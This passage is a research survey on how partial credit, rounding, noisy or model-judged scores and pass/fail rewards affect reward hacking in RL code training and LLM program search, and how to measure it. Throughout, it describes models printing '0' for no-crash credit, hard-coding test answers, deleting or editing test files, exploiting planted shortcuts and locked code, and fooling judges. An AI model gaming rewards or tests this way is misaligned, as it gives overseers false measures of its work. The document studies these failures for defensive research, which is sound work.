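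The drop of 9 to 11 points on Codeforces is convincing, but the LiveCodeBench difference could be chance, because two repeat runs with the normal reward scored 19.87 and 21.58.

The training method, GRPO, rewards printing "0" because it compares 32 attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model can't solve the problem, the best score it can get is 0.2, for a program that runs without crashing, and the surest way not to crash is to do almost nothing.

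The fixed string can also outscore honest attempts on average across all problems. If honest attempts pass with probability *p* and crash with probability *c*, they score *p* + 0.2(1 − *p* − *c*) on average, while the fixed string always scores 0.2. Honest attempts therefore score higher only if *p* is greater than *c*/4. Before training, Qwen solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua. At that rate, the fixed string would score higher if more than 44% of honest attempts crashed.

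### Settling for a partly correct program

Credit for passing some of the tests is harder to collect with an empty program, but it can make a partly correct one good enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to repair programs over several attempts. In early runs, the main reward was the share of tests passed, and the models learned to keep writing partly correct programs. The researchers replaced it with four steps:

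| Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half | 0.2 |
| Fewer than half | 0.0 |
| None | −0.1 |

The new reward is coarser, and it also changes the gaps between scores. A program that passes nine tests out of ten used to earn 90% of the full reward and now earns 20%. The wider gap between nearly passing and fully passing may have mattered more than the rounding. Chen and colleagues report no run that tests the two changes separately, and they give no figures from the early runs. They also kept a small continuous bonus for improving on the best earlier attempt, so the total reward still had more than four values.

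The stepped reward did not make the trained models resistant to bad tests. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests and counted how often a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong one. Qwen3 8B did this 229 times before training and 855 times afterwards. Some of the rise may reflect greater skill, because the count included only programs that also passed every correct public test. Adding swapped tests to the training data cut the number to 85.

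In *DeepCoder*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave their 14-billion-parameter model no partial credit. Its reward was 1 if it passed every sampled test and 0 otherwise. One reason they give is the fear that rewarding the share of tests passed would teach the model to print the answers to public tests or to pass only simple edge cases. They report no comparison with partial credit.

With 15 tests, a program that hard-codes two public answers would earn 0.13 from a reward based on the share of tests passed, and nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. But a program that hard-codes every answer earns full marks under either reward, and adding tests makes that harder to do. Luo and colleagues found that problems with fewer than five tests encouraged the model to recognise common cases and print memorised answers, so they removed those problems.

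Rewarding programs for the share of tests they pass may not change much in ordinary training. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared this reward with a pass/fail one. The share-based reward sped up early learning and ended slightly ahead when the model had one attempt per problem, but behind when it had many. The two versions solved nearly the same training problems, differing on only 97. This fits the earlier comparison, in which exploits became about equally common under both rewards. The share-based reward looks much safer than the no-crash rule, probably because a program usually has to make some progress to earn it.

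### Why training can stall halfway

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how a model can get stuck on half-right answers. In their simplified model, training raises an output's score inside the model (its logit) at a rate equal to

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model gives a half-right answer 30% of the time, a fully right answer 1% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. If half-right answers receive a reward of 0.5 and fully right ones receive 1, the average reward is 0.16. The half-right answer's logit then grows at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the right answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, so the half-right answer's logit initially grows about twelve times as fast. If only fully right answers are rewarded, the average reward is 0.01. The right answer's logit then grows at 0.0099, and the half-right answer's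 shrinks at 0.003.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the model could end up following only that one under partial credit, but it learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, the model learned both instructions with partial credit but failed to with the all-or-nothing reward.

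### When almost every program scores zero

An all-or-nothing reward can't teach a model that never succeeds, because every attempt gets the same score. Sijwali and Saha designed their staged score for this situation. The best of the three code models they benchmarked solved 14.3% of competition problems. About 60% of failures were wrong outputs and 25% were programs that printed nothing. A pass/fail reward gives both the same score as a syntax error.

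They trained a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and tested each version on 20 problems. The starting version passed no tests. After two phases of training, the model passed at least one test on one problem, and the share of its programs that parsed rose from 45% to 60%. Two versions with a single phase of training passed no tests, and fewer of their programs parsed than before training.

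One success in 20 is very weak evidence, and there was no comparison with a version trained on a pass/fail reward. The reported average rewards also don't match the staged score. The total reward was 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 for code without security warnings, and every program earned that 0.4. If 45% of programs parsed, the average should be at least 0.45, but Sijwali and Saha report 0.40. The evaluation may have left out the staged credit.

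*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) offers better evidence that partial credit can help. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming puzzles that the model rarely solved. One run used a pass/fail reward throughout, while the other gave credit for each test passed for the first 100 steps, then switched to pass/fail. The second run improved faster and more steadily, while the first improved slowly and sometimes got worse. The partial credit came from tests and lasted only 100 steps, so the model had less to gain from settling for partly correct programs.

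A program search could use the same schedule, giving credit for each test passed until a few programs pass every test, then rescoring the stored programs by the real objective. None of these experiments tested this schedule in a program search.

### How a search with a fixed model differs

Most program searches leave the model unchanged and keep the successful programs they find. In training, a rare correct program changes the model's weights slightly and is then discarded, so the model can learn to produce a common half-right answer instead. A search that keeps the higher-scoring program would replace the "0" program, which scores 0.6, as soon as it found a correct one, which scores 1.0.

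Partial credit could do more harm before that point. The same search would replace the program that forgets to print, which scores 0.4, with the "0" program, which scores 0.6. The proposer would then be editing a program with no algorithm. At FunSearch's starting temperature of 0.1, the 0.2 lead would make the "0" program about seven times as likely as the other to become a parent. The replacement matters little if the model can write the whole solution in one proposal, but the search could lose progress if the solution takes several edits.

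### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users recommends partial credit, which DeepCoder's reward doesn't give. Google Cloud says a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8 rather than None, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs that score None. It also warns that pass/fail or low-resolution scores leave many programs tied, so the scores don't separate near misses from poor attempts and parent selection stalls. The guide explains this advice but gives no measurements to support it. The advice is consistent with the step model of search time, in which unrewarded steps are slow to find.

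Google Cloud also warns in the guide that if a score is a weighted sum of several sub-scores, AlphaEvolve may find one that is easy to raise and neglect the rest. It advises lowering that sub-score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs, and checking the winning programs on held-out data. The designer would also need to look at each sub-score separately, because the easy one would probably be high on held-out data too.

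### A tie-breaker and its weight

One way to add detail without changing the main order is to use partial credit only to break ties. For a program that plays a game in a tournament, Google Cloud suggests:

score = matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible), with *w* < 1

Suppose program F wins six matches with 30% of the possible points, and program G wins five with 80%.

| Program | Matches won | Share of points | Score with *w* = 0.5 | Score with *w* = 3 |
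|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6 | 0.30 | 6.15 | 6.90 |
| G | 5 | 0.80 | 5.40 | 7.40 |

F stays ahead with *w* = 0.5, but with *w* = 3, G overtakes it despite winning fewer matches, and the search would favour programs that score more points over programs that win more matches. The shares of two programs can differ by at most 1, so a weight below 1 cannot outweigh a win. With a weight of 3, a lead of more than a third of the possible points outweighs a win.

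The limit of 1 applies only because wins come in whole numbers. If a draw counts as half a win, *w* must be below 0.5. If the main score is the share of 20 matches won, one match is worth 0.05, so *w* must be below 0.05.

Partial credit can be exploited even when its weight is small. The no-crash rule gives 0.2, far below the 1 for a full pass, so a program that prints "0" never outranks a correct one, yet the model still learned to print "0". Google Cloud's guide also requires the extra signal to rise as programs get closer to the real goal, and the no-crash rule fails this condition. Points in a match usually meet it, but a program that collects easy points while losing would still rank above all others with the same number of wins.

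### Penalties and gates

The same problem arises with penalties. Google Cloud recommends turning even hard constraints into penalties that grow with the size of the violation, so that the search can move toward valid programs. It also warns that AlphaEvolve may break a constraint when doing so raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it.

In the packing example, program E leaves out the biggest items and uses 160 bins, while the other programs use 203 to 212. If E leaves out 60 items, a penalty of 0.5 per missing item gives it a score of −160 − 30 = −190, and it still comes first. With a penalty of 1, it scores −220 and comes last. A designer who doesn't know how many bins each missing item saves can't be sure which penalty is large enough. A validity check that rejects any incomplete packing works however many bins the missing items save, just as the check on the number of tokens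 kept blocked the KV-cache exploit. However, rejecting incomplete packings means that one with a single missing item gets no more credit than an empty one.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a common failure in mathematics training, where a model earns a separate reward for laying out its answer properly. The layout reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Verma recommends a gate, which pays a bonus only if the answer is correct. Multiplying the layout reward by correctness, instead of adding the two, removes the incentive to lay out wrong answers well.

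Verma also trained an agent to look up answers to questions and rewarded it for how many words its answer shared with the reference answer. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In a program search, a stored program could similarly be kept for its partial credit while the number of complete solutions fell, and a log of the total score alone would not show that decline.

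A gate gives no guidance until a program passes, so it can't help a search find its first correct program. It is better suited to choosing among programs that already work, for example by favouring the faster of two correct kernels. To find a first correct program, a search needs partial credit that is hard to earn without progress. Credit for the share of varied tests passed is safer than credit for running or printing.

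## Does rounding help when scores are noisy or judged by a model?

Rounding blocks some of the false improvements that noise creates, but a well-chosen minimum margin blocks more. When a language model does the scoring, rounding may change almost nothing, because many judges already give only a few distinct scores.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally good programs, and each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-scoring program will appear about 3.2 points better than it is. This effect is called the *winner's curse*, and it occurs because picking the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck.

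The noise can come from the measurement or from the choice of test cases. A program's running time varies from run to run, so timing the winner again helps show whether it was lucky. A score on twenty fixed packing lists may be the same every time, but twenty other lists would give a different one. Only testing on new cases can reveal that kind of luck. It is a mild form of overfitting to the test cases, and it can happen without deliberate tuning.

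Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the case where the programs really do differ. If their true quality has a standard deviation of *s* and the noise has a standard deviation of *e*, the best-scoring of *K* programs on a fresh test set is overstated on average by:

*e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²) × κ

Here κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 programs, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. If *s* and *e* are both 1 point, the best of 1,000 programs appears to be 4.6 points above average but is really 2.3 above, so half of that apparent lead is luck.

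Hu and Tang tested this on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. Each round produced four rewrites, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

The score out of 16 was more inflated than the score out of 256. Because it came from fewer cases, it was both coarser, with 17 possible values instead of 257, and noisier. Rounding a 256-case score to 17 levels would remove detail without adding that noise, but Hu and Tang didn't try it.

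### A margin compared with rounding

Suppose the current program's true score is 50, and the search generates 1,000 more programs that are exactly as good, again with 1 point of noise. If the search accepts any score above the best so far, it will record about seven improvements and finish with a best score of about 53.2. If it requires a margin of 4 points over the current program, a new program has to score 54, and there is a 3% chance that any of the 1,000 will.

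If the evaluator rounds to the nearest 10 instead, noise will almost never lift a program worth 50 to 55, where it would be rounded up to 60. But if the current program is worth 54.9, its rounded score is 50, and an equally good proposal has a 46% chance of scoring at least 55, which rounds to 60. Noise of only 0.1 points can then look like a ten-point gain, and a later program that is really worth 60 would only tie with that proposal.

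The table compares the three rules. It assumes that the search knows the current program's true score and that, for rounding, this score is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bin.

| Rule | At least one false win in 1,000 equal proposals | Accepts a real 2-point gain | Accepts a real 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | almost certain | 98% | almost always |
| Margin of 4 points | 3% | 2% | 84% |
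| Round to the nearest 10 | 32% | 20% | 50% |

Rounding acts as a margin, as Zheng observed of the Ladder, but the size of that margin depends on how far the current program's score is from the next bin edge. A fixed margin gives the same protection at every score, but it also blocks nearly every 2-point gain, so a search that progresses in steps of that size would stall.

Better measurement avoids much of this trade-off but requires more timings. Averaging 16 independent timings of each program would cut the noise to a quarter of a point. A 1-point margin would then block false wins as effectively as the 4-point margin did, and the search would accept nearly every 2-point gain.

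### Margins over a whole search

A rule that improves single decisions may not improve the whole search. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that requiring a minimum margin, which it calls *threshold selection*, had improved individual steps on some problems, but its effect on the total time to a solution was unclear.

Hu and Tang's results leave the same doubt. Requiring each change to pass an ordinary significance test on only 16 items lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task for their two models. Another rule chose the best rewrite on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. Across all tasks, it scored 1.6 points lower than keeping the higher-scoring version, a gap small enough to be chance.

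They suggest that a search which keeps the higher score may already have a hidden margin. If a program whose true score is 50 gets a lucky 53.2, the next program has to beat 53.2. In their 16-item runs, the scores overstated changes accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, and changes accepted against an already selected program by 5.2. The smaller overstatement in the second case fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

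The strict rule that Sun and colleagues tested lost no real improvement, but it used 2,000 evaluation cases. A strict test on 16 cases rejects most real gains because the sample is too small to distinguish them from luck.

*PACE* (2026) describes a test that uses only as many cases as it needs. Each time the old and new programs get different results on a case, the test bets on the new one. According to Hu and Tang, it stakes half of its current wealth, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. To limit false acceptances to 5%, the test accepts a new program only once the wealth has grown twentyfold, which takes at least eight wins. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could still produce up to ten false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang also point out that the guarantee fails if the search reuses its test cases or tests only the best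 of several candidates.

### The same search with and without room to improve

Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, show how much depends on the size of the available improvements relative to the noise. They used a language model to evolve programs that rank hotels in search results, and scored the programs with NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when booked and clicked hotels are placed nearer the top.

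In the first set of searches, the model could change only the function that steers the ranking system's training. Scores rose steadily on the small set of queries used for selection. On about 60,000 held-out queries, however, the best evolved function beat its starting version by only 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero, and random search did at least as well. Most components of the evolved functions changed the score by less than 0.005, while the measurement noise was ±0.007 to ±0.009, so the search had mostly been selecting for noise.

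Patel and Patel then gave the search detailed diagnostics, including results for different groups of queries and information about the training process, but this didn't measurably change held-out results. Adding domain knowledge to the prompt made the search faster but didn't improve the gain that carried over to new queries. Raising the number of scoring queries from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled that gain.

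In the second set, the model could change the whole ranking pipeline, including the input features and how models were combined. Before running any search, the researchers built one improved pipeline by hand and required its gain to be at least 2.5 times the noise. It met this threshold. All three searches then found pipelines that beat a carefully tuned standard method on held-out queries, where about 70% of the gains measured during selection remained.

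Patel and Patel say that only the search space differed between the two sets. But the second set also had new feedback on the effect of each pipeline stage, and its prompt included lessons from the researchers' hand-built version. The search space is still the most likely explanation, since richer feedback had not helped in the first set.

Both sets used unrounded scores, so the experiment doesn't test rounding. A margin of about 0.01 would probably have rejected most of the false progress in the first set and accepted the largest gains in the second. It could not have made the first set succeed, because there was too little real improvement to find.

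### Judges that use only a few numbers

Some evaluators use a language model to grade a program's output, for example when the program writes text. The designer may give the judge a scale from 0 to 100, but the score has that much detail only if the judge uses it.

Landesberg (2026) tested rounding in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 3,741 prompts from 0 to 100. Picking the highest-scoring answer captured 20.7% of the improvement that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones. After Landesberg sorted the scores into 20 bins, the figure was still 20.7%, and the share of tied pairs rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

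GPT-5 had used only about 20 different scores before rounding, so the bins removed almost no detail. We therefore can't tell from this test whether rounding would be harmless for a more detailed score, such as a running time.

Judges also have favourite numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, asked GPT-5-mini to grade the same 2,284 answers on different scales:

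| Scale | Most common score | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% |

If the judge used only whole numbers on the first scale, each score carried at most about 1.2 bits of information on average, compared with 2.6 bits if all six scores were equally common. On the last scale, the most common score, 7.0, is only 80% of the way from the bottom to the top, so good answers looked worse than they did on the first scale. Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer removed much of this effect.

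The clustering varies between models. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), all 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's cross-graded scores were either 3.5 or 7.5, although the scale allowed every half point. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two OpenAI GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across the 1-to-10 scale, while two Qwen judges mostly scored near 10.

A judge whose scores jump between 3.5 and 7.5 already has the bin-edge problem, because a trivial edit that moves its score from one to the other looks like a four-point gain. Scores can also change without any edit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings of the same answer varied with the random seed.

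A shorter scale may therefore lose little. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that judges agreed with people most closely on the 0 to 5 scale and least closely on the 0 to 10 scale. But close agreement across a wide range of answers doesn't guarantee that a judge can distinguish one good program from another, which a search requires. Before rounding a judge's scores, a designer can count how many different values the judge has used.

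### What pass/fail verdicts hide

Coarse verdicts can also make it harder for people overseeing a search to notice a change in behaviour. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each pass/fail verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with a cutoff. If every score moves proportionally away from the cutoff, none crosses it, so no verdict changes.

Suppose the cutoff is 6 and these four answers move twice as far from it. The last column adds a middle grade for scores between 4 and 6.

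| Score before | Score after | Pass/fail | Three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | fail, then fail | not met, then not met |
| 4.5 | 3 | fail, then fail | partly met, then not met |
| 7 | 8 | pass, then pass | met, then met |
| 8 | 10 | pass, then pass | met, then met |

The failing answers have become much worse, but the pass rate is still 50%. The change shows up in the middle grade, which has lost one answer. Cole proves that if the scores follow a normal distribution, a second fixed cutoff is enough to detect any stretch of this kind.

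Cole checked the result with a judge that graded mathematics and science answers on seven criteria. Cole stretched the scores for one criterion at a time, which gave 14 test cases. Three grades revealed all 14 changes, while pass/fail verdicts revealed none. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

More grades can't always distinguish a real improvement from a confident or flattering style, which might raise the score on every criterion by the same amounts. Cole constructed two models whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points but whose grades had the same distribution on all seven criteria. Even unrounded scores would not distinguish two such models, so someone has to check the answers independently.

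These examples were constructed, and Cole searched for a naturally occurring change that was completely invisible but found none. Even so, the argument is another reason to log more detail than the search receives. When a model is the judge, designers have to request that detail, because a judge asked only for yes or no produces no finer grade to log.

### Replacing scores with comparisons

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a researcher's account of an evolutionary search that became less able to fool its judge after the team replaced numeric scores with comparisons.

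This is encouraging for coarse feedback, but switching to comparisons changed more than the amount of detail. A comparison hides how far apart two candidates are, but the judge also answers a different question and sees a second candidate. The new judge may also have had different weaknesses. To isolate the effect of losing detail, the team would have had to keep the original judge and report to the search only which candidate had scored higher.

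Comparisons can give a search more information than scores do. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers separately, 59.8% of pairs tied, but when GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it called only 3.9% of pairs a tie. Choosing by comparison captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, while choosing by score captured 21.1%. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't show. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget.

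A judge that separates more candidates also gives a search more chances to follow the judge's biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In a preliminary experiment, they showed the judge two solutions at a time and rewarded the one it preferred. They expected this to make the judge harder to fool, but the model learned to exploit it faster than when the judge assessed solutions one at a time, with the same total number of judgments. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness, and comparisons trained the model towards those preferences more efficiently. The experiment involved training a model rather than searching for programs, and it changed the judge's task as well as the form of the reward, so it can't isolate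 the effect of score detail.

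## How could the effect of score detail on exploits be measured?

No published experiment appears to have varied score detail in a program search and counted the exploits. Researchers could do this by running the same search many times, changing only how much detail the proposer and the selection rule receive. They would record when each run first finds an exploit and when it first finds a genuine improvement. The main obstacle is that natural exploits are often rare, so the experiment would need a lot of computation. Planting a loophole makes the experiment practical, but the results may not apply to natural loopholes.

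### The closest existing experiments

*Seq@K* (2026) gives models several attempts at a task and compares independent retries, pass/fail feedback and written critiques. On two coding benchmarks, pass/fail feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate within five attempts by 17 to 26 percentage points over independent retries. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, it changed the rate by at most 3.3 points. This difference between models suggests that a test with only one proposer could mislead, although the paper measured successes rather than exploits.

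Another 2026 study by Gallego is more relevant to this question. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that the study tested language models in social dilemmas, comparing a single reward with a reward plus four social measures. The extra measures produced more cooperation, and the study identified two kinds of exploit. But adding four measures gives the model new targets, which is different from reporting one score more precisely.

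*HypoEvolve* (2026), a search for hypotheses about cancer, tested feedback and selection separately. Giving the generator feedback changed two quality scores by −0.017 and −0.010. Repeating the runs without feedback changed them by +0.012 and +0.028, so the feedback effect was no larger than the noise. Choosing parents by score instead of at random raised the population's averages by 0.075 and 0.128. The feedback test used a different baseline system, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, and neither concerns exploits.

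Bertran and colleagues varied score detail only in the prompt, but their agents overfitted too little for a difference to show.

### Varying the prompt and the selection rule

The experiment needs separate settings for the scores in the prompt and the scores used in selection. Each can be exact, rank, binned or pass/fail, which gives 16 combinations. In one combination, the prompt includes packing program C's exact score of −208, while the selection rule uses only the fact that C passed.

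The selection rule has to respond to the distances between scores. A common rule, which draws two stored programs and keeps the better one, uses only the order of scores, so it would behave identically with exact scores and with ranks. Softmax responds to distances, but how strongly it favors high scores depends on their scale. Researchers could therefore take a population without exploits and adjust the temperature for each form of score until the top tenth of programs gets the same share of draws under every form. If half the programs pass, that share can't exceed 20%, because pass/fail scores give every passing program the same chance of being drawn.

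The prompt can also reveal more than the displayed score. Listing programs from worst to best shows their ranks, so every version of the prompt should list them in random order. Error messages should be the same in every version and contain no scores. The proposer also shouldn't be able to run code, because it could then measure the exact score itself. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) notes that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and similar systems normally produce each program in a single model request without tools for running code, whereas its own agent runs experiments between evaluations.

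Every run should use the same evaluator, model, starting programs, token budget and method of editing code. Cheng and colleagues observed that letting a model rewrite whole files made exploits more frequent and subtler than limiting it to small edits. One rewritten program bypassed an undefined memory limit by catching the error it raised and continuing to run. Restrictions on editing also need to be enforced, since the exploit at proposal 1,264 in the KV-cache search by Poudel and colleagues changed code that was supposed to be locked.

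A simple search would make the results easier to interpret. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) started from a search that keeps improving its best program and added OpenEvolve's components one at a time. OpenEvolve-style search was competitive but not always the best, so an experiment without islands and other extras could still be realistic.

Two controls would help. One gives the proposer no feedback and always starts from the original program, which shows how often it writes the exploit unaided. The other, a placebo, shows real scores beside the wrong programs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) used a placebo to separate the value of accurate feedback from the value of trying again. After correcting unreliable test answers, it found that independent sampling with the same budget beat evolution by 6 to 19 percentage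 points.

Replaying old logs is a good first step because it takes little compute. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) held a recorded sequence of candidates fixed and changed only which test results the evaluator received. It then measured how much worse the ten programs that seemed best were than the ten that were actually best. The same method could show how soon an exploit would have become a parent if scores had been rounded. But a replay can't show what the proposer would have written from different parents or a different prompt, because the programs in a log are already written.

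### Recording which comes first

Every run should privately log each program's exact score, parents, held-out results and token count. Suppose three runs of 200 proposals go like this:

| Run | First exploit | First genuine improvement | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal 40 | Proposal 90 | Exploit |
| 2 | None by 200 | Proposal 25 | Improvement |
| 3 | None by 200 | None by 200 | Neither |

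Runs 2 and 3 are *censored* for exploits, which means that they found none within 200 proposals, so the full wait is unknown. Dropping censored runs would distort the comparison. Suppose 80% of runs with exact scores find an exploit, after 90 proposals on average, while 20% of pass/fail runs find one, after 60 on average. Averaging only the runs that found an exploit would make the pass/fail search look faster, even though far fewer of its runs found one. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a relapse, accounts for censored runs.

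Each run should continue after its first discovery, so that it can provide the times of both the genuine rule and the exploit. It should also be long enough to include slow discoveries. A 200-proposal version of the run by Poudel and colleagues would have missed both the genuine rule, found at proposal 1,073, and the exploit, found at proposal 1,264.

Measuring the effect requires separate times for the exploit and the improvement, because their order alone doesn't show which time changed. In the race model, pass/fail scores made the one-edit exploit come first more often only by delaying the improvement. The order would have shifted the same way if exploits had appeared sooner.

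The experiment should count how many runs contain an exploit, rather than the total number of exploits. In a word game from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models often played several rounds before they first cheated. After that, they almost always cheated again. Later exploits in the same run therefore add little evidence about discovery.

### Labelling the exploits

An artificial task can make exploits easy to identify. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants a shortcut in each of three small machine-learning tasks. In one task, the rows of data are grouped, as if each group were a set of readings from the same device. Each group has four rows in the training data and one in the public test set. About 40% of the variation in the target comes from measured features, 40% from an offset that the group's rows share, and 20% from noise.

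A model that doesn't use the exploit can learn only the part of the target due to the features. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1, its error can't fall much below √0.6, or about 0.77. A program that averages the group's four training rows also picks up the offset, which cuts the error to about √(0.2 + 0.2/4), or 0.5. This lookup fails on a hidden test set with new groups.

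With 2,000 public test rows, chance typically changes the honest error by only about 0.01, so a program that scores 0.6 must be using a shortcut. The designers can tell this without reading its code, but only because they know the best honest score.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven coding agents 1,258 times in all and used two language models as judges. On average, the judges classed 57.1% of the final programs as exploits, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 82.5% on the grouped task and 72.5% on another task, where the test set contains near-copies of training rows. It was 16.3% on the third, where the labels are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn. Telling the agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

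The two judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs, but less often on the coin-flip task, where one flagged 11.7% of programs and the other 21.0%. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 mostly difficult cases. Where the highest score possible without an exploit is known, checking whether a program exceeds it is therefore a better way to label exploits than using the judges.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect exploits on 154 hard programming problems. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers checked the flagged programs by hand.

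| Method | What it caught | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 exploits and 3 programs that relied on partial rules of thumb | Flagged 4 honest programs and passed several dishonest or incomplete ones |
| Check for edited test files | 1 edit and 5 deletions, all by Gemini | The edit accompanied a correct program, and the deletions came after the tests had passed |
| GPT-5 as judge | Every known exploit on problems with clear specifications | 1 false alarm on those problems, then 2 false alarms and 2 misses on nine ambiguous ones |

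The judge detected exploits best, but this result may overstate how well it works. People reviewed only 27 cases in detail, so an exploit that every method missed would not count as a miss. Contest programs are also short and easier to judge than most systems code.

A program search experiment should combine several methods of detecting exploits. A corrected evaluator, run privately, catches exploits of the planted defect, and held-out tests catch overfitting. A judge can look for exploits that no one planned, and people can then review disputed cases without knowing which form of feedback the search used. None of these labels should reach the search. Ishibashi and colleagues barred flagged programs from becoming parents, which is sensible in practice but would interfere with the effect being measured here.

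Failed exploit attempts need a separate label, because an exploit by definition raises the score. In EVILGENIE, some programs with hard-coded answers still failed the visible tests. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found that the typical first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the typical first success came at 76%. Coarse feedback might lengthen the gap between attempt and success, since an agent with a half-working exploit would get less help finishing it.

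A study could reasonably count a program as a genuine improvement if it passes every check and beats the starting program on new cases by more than the noise. When Gallego timed the same kernels repeatedly, the scores varied by less than 1% on three tasks but by about 10% on a fourth, so a 5% gain on the fourth could be luck.

### How many runs would it take?

Suppose a share *p* of runs with exact scores find an exploit, and a coarser score halves this to *q* = *p*/2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each version needs about this many runs:

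*n* = 7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If *p* is 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.1875) / 0.0625, or 55 runs. The table includes the natural rates that Oved and colleagues found and one from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests agents on tasks with realistic shortcuts such as skipping a verification step.

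| Runs with an exploit under exact scores | Example | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Transaction scheduling | 1,845 |
| 6.5% | Thaman's tasks | 686 |
| 18.3% | PRISM | 218 |
| 50% | A suitable planted loophole | 55 |
| 82.5% | BAITBENCH's grouped task | 18 |

At a 50% rate, comparing two versions would take under 1 billion tokens, instead of the 25 billion estimated earlier for transaction scheduling.

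The 16 combinations require only 14 runs each, or 224 in total, because each prompt setting appears with all four selection settings and so gets at least the required 55 runs. This assumes that the prompt has a similar effect under every selection setting. Comparing each coarser form with exact scores in each channel takes six tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests raises the total to about 350 runs.

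A very high base rate is less useful than the last row suggests, because when most runs find the exploit, slowing its discovery changes the final share less. If each proposal has a constant chance of producing the exploit and 82.5% of runs find it, halving that chance still leaves 58% of runs finding it. Much of the information is then in when runs find the exploit. A standard test of this timing needs about 66 runs that find the exploit, across both versions, to detect that discovery is half as fast. At a base rate of 50%, getting those 66 takes about 83 runs per version.

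Showing that exploits slow down *more* than improvements is harder, because both slowdowns are uncertain. Detecting a twofold difference between them takes about 130 runs with an exploit and 130 with an improvement, or about 165 runs per version if each turns up in half the runs with exact scores. This comparison answers the main question, so it should determine the number of runs planned.

### Do planted loopholes behave like natural ones?

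An experiment could be misleading if its only planted loophole takes a single edit to exploit. The race model predicts that score detail won't change how soon a search finds such an exploit, so a null result wouldn't show whether score detail affects exploits that build up through small gains. The experiment should therefore include at least two loopholes. One could be a missing check that a program can exploit after a single deletion, and the other a condition that the evaluator tests only at separate points, so that a program can violate it a little more with each edit. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes other realistic problems that loopholes could be based on, including floating-point edge cases and leaked test data.

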